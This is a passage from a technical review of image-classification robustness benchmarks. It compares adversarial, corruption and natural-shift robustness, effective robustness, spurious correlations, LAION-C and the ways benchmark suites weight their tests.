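$A_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ is the accuracy under a one-step gradient attack, and $A_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ is the accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack, both with a budget of 8/255. $A_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the accuracy on ImageNet-C. The third score covers images from other domains, such as sketches, silhouettes and ImageNet-R.

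Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or other domains. But the result depends on which models they include. Both correlations were negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. The negative correlations appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, not in those trained on a larger version of the dataset. When Hesse and colleagues used a smaller set of models similar to one in an earlier study, they got positive correlations of 0.65 and 0.69, as that study had.

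Comparisons between matched groups of models are easier to interpret, because each group differs from its ordinary counterpart mainly in one respect. The figures are averages, before and after the change:

| Change | Models per group | Simple attacks | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 12% → 52% | 4% → 68% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| Learning from unlabelled images first | 25 | 16% → 24% | 7% → 7% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% |
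| More training data, transformers | 16 | 21% → 17% | 9% → 5% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% |
| Training on images and text together | 24 | 18% → 10% | 9% → 1% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
| "A1", a long modern training recipe | 19 | 12% → 47% | 3% → 5% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |

None of these changes clearly improved all three kinds of robustness, so the finding from 2021 still holds. Learning from unlabelled images came closest, but its benefit against attacks disappeared under AutoAttack. Training on images and text raised accuracy in other domains to the level of clean accuracy but made models more vulnerable to attacks.

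For adversarial training, the small changes in the last two columns were not statistically significant. Adversarial training also lowered average accuracy on clean images from 82% to 74%, which the scores leave out. Multiplying the scores by these clean accuracies gives an accuracy on corrupted images of roughly 54% for the ordinary models and 46% for the adversarially trained ones. The ordinary models would therefore be a better choice for classifying images in bad weather.

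AutoAttack shows that almost none of the A1 networks' large apparent gain in robustness to attacks is real. Their collapse is even more striking because AutoAttack probably ran with a smaller budget than the simple attacks, since the adversarially trained models scored higher under it. The A1 networks' 6% on corruptions is also surprising, because it amounts to an accuracy of about 5% on ImageNet-C, while Mintun and colleagues measured about 42% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the recipe fits models too closely to their training images, but a result this extreme deserves an independent check.

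These networks may also have distorted the overall correlations. Counting those trained with two shorter versions of the recipe, which had similar results, they make up as many as 57 of the 326 models. All of them score high against simple attacks and very low on corruptions, which would lower the correlation.

Hesse and colleagues preferred the simple attacks because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy. They report that their statistically significant correlations stay the same with AutoAttack, but a ranking of models that almost all fail contains little information about robustness. A correlation across mostly undefended models also cannot show what happens when developers train a model to resist attacks, and the matched groups are better evidence on that.

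### Agreement with people on generated images

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models also categorize images more as people do. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained against l-infinity attacks at 4/255, with accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack, and looked for images on which two of them disagreed.

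The images came from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers $u$. For each pair of classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and each pair of classes $A$ and $B$, a search program adjusted $u$ to minimise

$$-\log f_1\big(A\mid x(u)\big) - \log f_2\big(B\mid x(u)\big),$$

where $x(u)$ is the generated image. The value is low only if one classifier is confident that the image shows, say, a lion while the other is confident that it shows a race car. Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, which make 56 ordered pairs, and kept three images for each pair of classes and each of the six pairs of models. That gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

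On the images made to expose it, each of the four models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

The four models' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because the two models in each pair always disagreed and every answer matched exactly one of them. A single model could still have scored much higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The near-chance results therefore show that none of the four matched people's judgements clearly better than the others, but they don't measure how closely robust models in general match them.

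Better evidence on that comes from 17 other RobustBench models, which were not used to make the images. These models share some of people's judgements, but they agreed with individual participants much less often than participants agreed with each other (67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3%). Among the 17, models with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with participants significantly more often.

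This test does not measure accuracy in deployment. The generated images have no correct label, only the one most people chose, and some show forms that are hard to name. People also had to choose one of two labels. The search selected images on which robust models disagree, and such images may be rare among the photographs that a product receives. The models were trained to resist small changes to photographs, and Reznik and colleagues did not restrict the images to such changes, so the models did not fail at what they were trained to do.

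The study includes no ordinary models for comparison, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to bring models' judgments closer to people's. In earlier experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

### Where carry-over has support

Carry-over depends on the direction, the dataset and the strength of the change:

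| Robustness to | Tested on | Models and strengths | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box l-infinity attacks | Black-box attacks of the same size | ImageNet, 4/255 (Djilani and colleagues) | Strong |
| l1 attacks | l-infinity attacks | CIFAR-10, 2000/255 to 4/255 (Tramèr and Boneh) | Substantial |
| l-infinity attacks | l1 attacks | CIFAR-10, 4/255 to 2000/255 (Tramèr and Boneh) | Weak |
| l-infinity attacks | Rotations and shifts | CIFAR-10, up to 30 degrees and three pixels (Tramèr and Boneh) | Almost none |
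| l2 and l-infinity attacks | Common corruptions | CIFAR-10, usual budgets (Croce and colleagues) | Moderate, better for l2 |
| Small-norm attacks | Common corruptions | ImageNet, 11 matched pairs (Hesse and colleagues) | None found |
| Small-norm attacks | Visible disguises | ImageNet, 16 broad classes (Stimberg and colleagues) | None found |
| Some corruptions | Similar corruptions | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (Mintun and colleagues) | Strong |

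A fixed l-infinity test is therefore a good substitute for tests with weaker attackers who make the same kind of change, but a poor one for tests of rotation, weather or disguise. On ImageNet, models that score higher on it can do worse in bad weather. The maker of a wildlife camera should test directly on images with fog and snow, and the owner of an upload filter should test rotations, disguises and combined changes.

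## Do benchmark scores predict accuracy on naturally changed images?

Nobody can collect labelled photographs from every place where a classifier will be used, so developers would like to use an existing benchmark score instead. The score could predict how accurate a model will be on photographs from a new place, which of several models will do best, or which training method will help. A score can be good for one of these predictions and useless for another.

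### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers often mistake higher accuracy on the standard test for robustness. In its example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five.

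To separate the two, they plot many ordinary models by clean accuracy and accuracy under the shift, and fit a line through the points. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a clean accuracy of $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift. An ordinary model on the line scores zero. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so Taori and colleagues first convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which has no upper limit, and fit the line on that scale.

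Take an invented shift whose line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5. A clean accuracy of 80% converts to 1.386. The line gives 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.748, which converts back to 67.9%. Here are an ordinary network and two versions of it with different robustness training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy the line predicts | Actual accuracy under the shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
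| Ordinary | 80% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 |
| Method A | 80% | 67.9% | 71.0% | +3.1 |
| Method B | 70% | 56.5% | 62.0% | +5.5 |

Method B has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much adding the method to a network changes its accuracy on those photographs. Relative robustness is +3.1 points for method A and −5.9 for method B. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

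### How well clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. Their main text counts 78 ordinary models, 86 that use a robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data. These add up to 194, ten fewer than the stated total.

Seven of the conditions are natural shifts. One is ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on the old and new images, but every ordinary model does worse on the new ones. Clean accuracy still predicts accuracy on the new images almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding ($r^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the fitted line explains). The $r^2$ is 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for another set whose categories match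 ImageNet's poorly.

ImageNet-A is an exception because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A test set built from one model's mistakes can therefore be much easier for later models than it first appears.

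Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to images from practical applications. They used a similar conversion of the accuracies:

| Training images | New test images | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the original collection | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
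| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, after training on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, models stayed on the same line when Miller and colleagues changed the models' size, stopped training early or used as little as 1% of the training images. Even old methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on that line.

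### Why the points fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of the pattern. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an image is a list of $d$ numbers that scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of its weighted sum. The shift changes the centre from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread from $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. (This $\beta$ is a constant, not the fitted line above.) The two accuracies are then related by

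$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, the conversion used for the table above.

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the cosine is about 0.018 and the points stay close to the line.

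An attacker who knows the weights would choose $\Delta$ to point directly against them. The cosine is then −1, about 55 times the typical random value in magnitude. This helps explain why clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy so poorly. Training on other images can also break the pattern, because those images may contain information about $\Delta$. This is consistent with the results on wildlife photographs, where networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line. It did not happen with satellite photographs, perhaps because they are all taken from above, which makes ImageNet's varied viewpoints less useful.

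Real images are far more complicated than this model, but one of its predictions held up. It predicts that the linear relationship should break down if the shift changes how pixel values vary together. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images causes such a change, and $R^2$ was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

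The worst exception was Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast tissue in which models look for tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

The line is also limited in practice because its slope and height differ from one shift to another. Somebody has to test several models on labelled images from a new setting before clean accuracy can predict exact results there. The line works well for estimating how the next model will do on ImageNetV2, but it can't be used to predict how any model will do in a forest where nobody has tested one.

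### What robustness scores add

A robustness benchmark is supposed to measure something that clean accuracy does not. Taori and colleagues tested this by comparing models' effective robustness on artificial changes and on ImageNetV2, using only models with robustness training or extra data. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for average effective robustness across image corruptions and −0.05 for attacks bounded in l2 or l-infinity norm. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

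Part of the reason is that models showed little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, some of the best scored only 1.1 to 2.1 points, all after training on much more data. When differences are this small, even a good predictor can show a weak correlation. But the low scores still count against the training methods, since several had made large gains on corruptions or attacks and almost none on ImageNetV2.

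Other natural shifts gave more varied results:

| Training | Natural shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, average | Worst of several similar frames, first video set | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| Adversarial training, average | Worst of several similar frames, second video set | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | ImageNet-R | +11.2 | Not stated |
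| Adversarial training with feature denoising | ImageNet-R | +22.7 | +5.7 |

The averages for relative robustness cover only ResNet-50 models. The video tests resemble an attack because a model has to classify every frame in a group of nearly identical frames correctly. Adversarial training made models steadier across these frames than their clean accuracy would suggest. On the first set, however, ordinary models were still more accurate because their clean accuracy was so much higher. This is a real example of the trade-off in method B.

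Training on artificially changed images can sometimes prepare a model for natural changes. DeepAugment, for example, improved accuracy on ImageNet-R's drawings and sculptures but not on ImageNetV2. Testing on only one of these datasets would therefore understate or overstate how widely DeepAugment helps.

Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. The variety of the images may therefore matter more than their number. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that later research on CLIP, a web-scale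 model trained on images and text, reached the same conclusion. In Hesse and colleagues' 2025 comparison, training on images and text gave the largest gain on other kinds of image, so varied data has continued to help newer models.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Taori and colleagues mostly tested averages over large collections of corruptions that nobody had chosen for their predictive value. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to choose better ones. They began with 40 candidates and measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$, divided by its clean accuracy. If $m_1$ trained on $c_1$, $m_2$ trained on $c_2$ and $s$ trained only on clean images, the overlap between the two corruptions is

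$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 80%, and training on noise raises it to 62%. Noise training provides 12 of the 30 points that blur training does, a fraction of 0.4. If blur training provides 0.2 of the gain that noise training does under noise, the overlap is 0.3, the average of the two fractions.

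Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five have an obvious theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 classifiers, the correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another averaged 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.

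They then assembled thousands of random suites and compared each one with five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. For each of the 21 classifiers, they measured how many points of accuracy it lost on the suite and on the natural images. These are the average correlations between the two:

| Make-up of the suite | Number of corruptions | Mean correlation |
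|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 6 | 0.668 |
| Two from each of three categories | 6 | 0.694 |
| One from each of six categories | 6 | 0.716 |
| Two from each of six categories | 12 | 0.740 |
| Three from each of six categories | 18 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories improved the correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption suites so that some categories dominated, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. They also tested ImageNet-C, which has many noises and blurs, and ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model changes its answer as an image changes slightly. Neither had a mean correlation above 0.702.

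This is good evidence that the choice of corruptions matters, but it contradicts Taori and colleagues less than it seems to. Laugros and colleagues measured lost accuracy, not effective robustness, so part of the correlation may only reflect how good the networks are in general. They say their classifiers had comparable clean accuracies, but the set runs from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on extra images. They also could not explain why the new suites predicted ImageNetV2 less well (a correlation of 0.785) than the old ones did (0.857 and 0.920).

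A manufacturer could still use the method to avoid paying for five tests that all measure blur. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on current models, measuring effective robustness, to show that the method identifies useful training techniques.

### When the more accurate model does worse

Clean accuracy can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose the cows in a training set usually stand on grass and the camels on sand. A model that relies on the background will do well on similar photographs but badly when the backgrounds are swapped. Researchers call such a misleading clue a spurious correlation. The more a model relies on the background, the higher its clean accuracy and the lower its accuracy after the swap.

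Earlier studies of many models had not reported this reversal, and Teney and colleagues suspected that the choice of models had hidden it. They produced 1,000 models by taking ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retraining only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data and from ten random starting points. For nearly all the networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

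The pattern was clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 final layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced models with a much wider range of accuracies. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar hospitals up to a point, then fell as accuracy at the familiar hospitals kept rising. When they put all ten networks on one graph and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the downward trend disappeared. Any study that trains every model for the same time could also miss the trend.

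Teney and colleagues found reversals to different degrees on four of five other datasets, including one of birds on land and water backgrounds. Many researchers use clean accuracy to decide when to stop training, which on these datasets would discard the models that do best after the shift. The paper places ImageNetV2 at the mild end of its range of shifts, where clean accuracy remains a good guide. It also says that nobody knows how common the reversals are.

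Errors in the training data may make a negative correlation between accuracy before and after a shift more common. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause one. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier must have a large error after the shift.

### Could a tidy line mean that the test is wrong?

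On most benchmarks, the model with the highest clean accuracy also scores best, which is odd if spurious correlations do so much harm. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks are flawed because their shifts do not change the spurious correlations enough to hurt the models that use them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One model recognises cows and camels by shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Another looks only at the background:

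| Test | Images with the usual background | Shape model | Background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| New, mild shift | 88% | 85% | 88% |
| New, strong shift | 30% | 85% | 30% |

Only the strong shift shows that relying on the background is harmful. The mild shift preserves the models' ranking, so a researcher who tested only that shift might conclude that this reliance is harmless.

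Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of the danger. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs, but many of the X-rays showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen and colleagues worked out when a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious correlations, and showed that clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. The revised abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that most of the leading datasets still show this correlation. It suggests building tests around events that change the usual clues, such as a pandemic. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations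 Benchmarks* (2024) sets a related requirement that ordinary training must fail on a spurious correlations benchmark.

The argument is convincing for tests of spurious correlations, but ImageNetV2 is still useful. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when researchers repeat the image collection, and users may well face a change that mild. Choosing benchmarks only because they lack a linear trend could also favor noisy ones. Miller and colleagues suggested that the variation on Camelyon17 could come partly from the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital, which makes the test set effectively smaller.

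A linear trend between clean accuracy and average accuracy on new images can also hide failures within a single test set. Suppose one extra point of clean accuracy comes with a three-point gain on half of the new images and a one-point loss on the other half. Average accuracy on the new images still rises by one point. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to search for images on which accuracy falls in this way. In widely used benchmarks, the researchers found groups of images on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse, and some of these groups contained more than half of the test set.

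A search through enough images will find some such groups by chance. But the images in a group share recognisable content, which makes the finding more persuasive and gives a developer something to check. A maker of wildlife cameras, for instance, could test whether the model with the higher average accuracy does worse on one species or one kind of background.

### Practical datasets, regions and real cameras

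Most of these results compare one research dataset with another. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took ImageNet networks with clean accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained them further on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as classifying images from camera traps and satellites. On several of the six, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. Data augmentation helped on some tasks where newer network designs did not. Because the networks were trained on images from each task, the study tests whether ImageNet accuracy predicts which network is the best one to start from, but doesn't test how accurate a finished model remains when the images change.

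In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 trained models on two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world. Progress on ImageNet came with up to 2.5 times as much progress on the usual robustness benchmarks as on these photographs. The gap in accuracy between regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. A newer model may still be more accurate in every region despite a larger gap, but its average score would overstate its accuracy in the region where it does worst. Retraining only the last layer on more representative images reduced the gaps by more than two thirds.

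For ImageNet-ES, introduced in 2024, Baek and colleagues took 202,000 pictures with a real camera while varying the light and the camera's settings. Training on such variations together with the usual digital augmentations improved results on both ImageNet-C and the new pictures, so robustness to artificial changes and robustness to real ones were partly related here. Better camera settings also raised accuracy considerably without a larger model, an effect that a benchmark of fixed images cannot measure.

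A small labelled sample from a particular site can measure a model's accuracy there more directly than any of these scores. With 500 independent photographs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about four points either way. That is too wide to separate two good models, but it would easily reveal a drop as large as the one on Camelyon17. Independence matters because 500 pictures of the same deer on the same night would be a poor guide to accuracy over the rest of the year.

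## What is gained and lost when a suite grows

Researchers need shared tests to compare training methods, and many want to test more kinds of image change because resistance to one kind often doesn't carry over to another. A wider suite covers more of the conditions in which classifiers are used. It can also expose methods that suit only one test, as ImageNet-C-bar did for several kinds of data augmentation. Some tests also need replacing because models now do too well on them for the scores to be useful.

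### How tests age

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe a benchmark's life cycle in *The Benchmark Lottery*. Somebody proposes it, researchers adopt it in influential papers, and scores climb until the remaining gains are too small to matter. Then somebody renews it by publishing a harder version. They count ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as renewals of ImageNet.

A test can also become less informative with use, because researchers see how earlier models did on it and build on the best ones. In theory, after far more attempts than there are test images, a score may no longer reflect how good a model is. Dehghani and colleagues report that studies of newly collected test sets and of machine-learning contests found much less of this effect than the theory allows.

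ImageNet-C has a different problem, caused by training data. In 2019, most classifiers were trained on ImageNet's photographs, so heavy noise and blur were new to them. Web-scale models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet, many of them noisy, blurred or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A web-scale model with a high ImageNet-C score may therefore cope well with unfamiliar corruptions, or it may have seen similar ones in training. The difference might not matter to a camera maker, but ImageNet-C was meant to measure how well models handle corruptions they haven't seen.

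Their replacement uses six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the internet. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, producing about 131,000 images. The table shows the mean percentage accuracy over the five strengths for people and for the two best models they list. Random guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | EVA-G | EVA02-L | Best human | Average human |
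|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 48.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Short vertical strokes replace all detail | 53.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Blocks and colours slide sideways | 70.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares turn lighter or darker | 97.2 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 81.0 | 76.4 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
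| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Mean | | 67.5 | 66.8 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues give two further reasons to think that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. Models classify them less accurately, and by a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the training pictures while ImageNet-C is about 40. The lower accuracy is weak evidence, since a distortion can make an image hard to classify simply by hiding the object. The distance is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the training data contains no such pictures, and photo mosaics and glitch art are both popular online. Two of the distortions also resemble ImageNet-UA's Glitch and Kaleidoscope attacks, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

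The new test separates models better. Nine web-scale models' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on it, compared with about 10 on older robustness datasets. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66, so the tests rank about one pair of models in six in opposite orders.

### Did the models beat people?

The human figures come from 19 students who sat in a darkened room, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Together they judged 11,400 pictures. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students judged each distortion, and the "best human" mean must combine scores from several people.

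Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unexpected distortions, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. But the models' lead comes from the last three rows. On the first three, the best humans average 64.0%, compared with 63.3% for EVA02-L and 57.7% for EVA-G.

At full strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the background. A model that recognises a boat from the water around it is marked correct, but it would probably fail on a boat in a car park. The paper's figures for these two distortions also need checking because they are inconsistent. One large vision transformer's accuracy on geometric shapes is listed as 64.4% in one place and as five values that average about 12% in another.

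The paper also tested two multimodal models, which accept text as well as images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, close to the best humans. Both models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them several times, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

LAION-C will also become less useful as a test over time. When Li and colleagues trained the same transformer on some 336,000 images with the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. They did this to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified, and they ask others not to train on the distortions. But anyone who collects training images from the internet may include copies of the test images without noticing.

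### How the choice of tests decides the winner

EVA-G leads LAION-C by 0.7 points. Without the sticker distortion, EVA02-L would lead by 72.0% to 70.3%. Both leads are smaller than the roughly three-point difference that the LAION-C paper treats as statistically significant, but a leaderboard would still rank one model first.

Dehghani and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of tasks a lottery, and found it in several well-known suites. None of these measures robustness, although the second is about images:

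- SuperGLUE has eight language tasks. There are 70 ways to pick four of them, and six different models came first depending on the pick. The top three changed even more often.
- VTAB has 19 image tasks in three categories, and each category had a different winner among 32 models. On some individual tasks, the ranking ran opposite to the overall one.
- On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner of 11 models came first on none of the five individual tasks in the comparison.

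The same thing can happen when a suite grows by a single test. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy under blur, 60% under noise and 10% under rotation, while model B keeps 45% under each. B has the higher mean, 45% against 43.3%. If a second kind of blur is added, so similar to the first that both models repeat their scores, A leads by 47.5% to 45%, although the new test adds no information about either model.

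| Score | A, three families | B, three families | A, with second blur | B, with second blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 43.3 | 45 | 47.5 | 45 |
| Mean, with the two blurs averaged first | 43.3 | 45 | 43.3 | 45 |
| Geometric mean | 33.0 | 45 | 38.3 | 45 |
| Worst family | 10 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Families won | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The reversal comes from the weights. If rotation makes up a share $w$ of the score, A's mean is $60-50w$, which is above 45 whenever $w$ is less than 30%. Rotation counts for a third of the score in the original suite, and adding the second blur reduces that to a quarter.

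A plain mean therefore implies a frequency for each change, whether or not the suite's designers intended one. For a user with only one rotated image in ten, model A is better.

### Which score suits which user

Let $r_{ik}$ be 1 if a model classifies image $i$ correctly under family $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ images and $K$ families, the accuracy on one family is $a_k=\frac1N\sum_i r_{ik}$, and the three most useful scores are

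$$\text{mean}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k,\qquad \text{worst family}=\min_k a_k,\qquad \text{per-image worst case}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_k r_{ik}.$$

The mean score suits someone who meets all the conditions, such as the owner of many wildlife cameras in different places. If fog is more common than snow, the mean should give fog more weight. The score on the worst family matters more to someone who could be stuck with one condition for months, such as the owner of a single camera in a valley that is foggy all winter.

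The per-image worst case, which Stimberg's group used for disguised images, suits an upload filter. It is the strictest of the three scores and depends on how much a model's errors overlap, so model A could score anywhere from 0% to 10% and model B anywhere from 0% to 45%. Maintainers who want to offer this score have to publish the result for every image.

Duplicate tests don't affect the two worst-case scores, but a single bad test can make them uninformative. Neither score can rise when a suite grows, and a family that no model can handle pushes every model's scores towards zero, as happened on MultiRobustBench.

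### Weights that ignore duplicates

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, a method that is meant to make duplicate tests harmless so that designers can add every test they have. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a mixture of models to maximize the score and the other chooses a mixture of tests to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mixture, and the second player's mixture gives the weights for the tests.

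With the accuracies above, the first player picks B, which guarantees 45%. The second player must give rotation at least 30% of the weight, because otherwise the first player would switch to A. Extra copies of the blur test cannot change that, so they can never put A ahead of B.

The method has drawbacks that Balduzzi and colleagues partly concede. Users lose control over the weights, and the weights depend on which models are in the comparison. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the ranking may depend on just a few tests, and that ignoring copies leaves users no way to mark some tests as more important. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers a more general method that also ignores copies, so the second objection would apply to it too. That objection is serious in robustness testing, because a user who knows that fog is common should be able to give it more weight.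 Averaging similar tests first, as in the table's second row, is cruder but easier to understand and adjust.

### Counting failures instead of looking for one

A suite can also grow by measuring a familiar perturbation in a new way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, estimate how often random changes to the same image cause an error, instead of searching for one change that does. They define the probabilistic robustness of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

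$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

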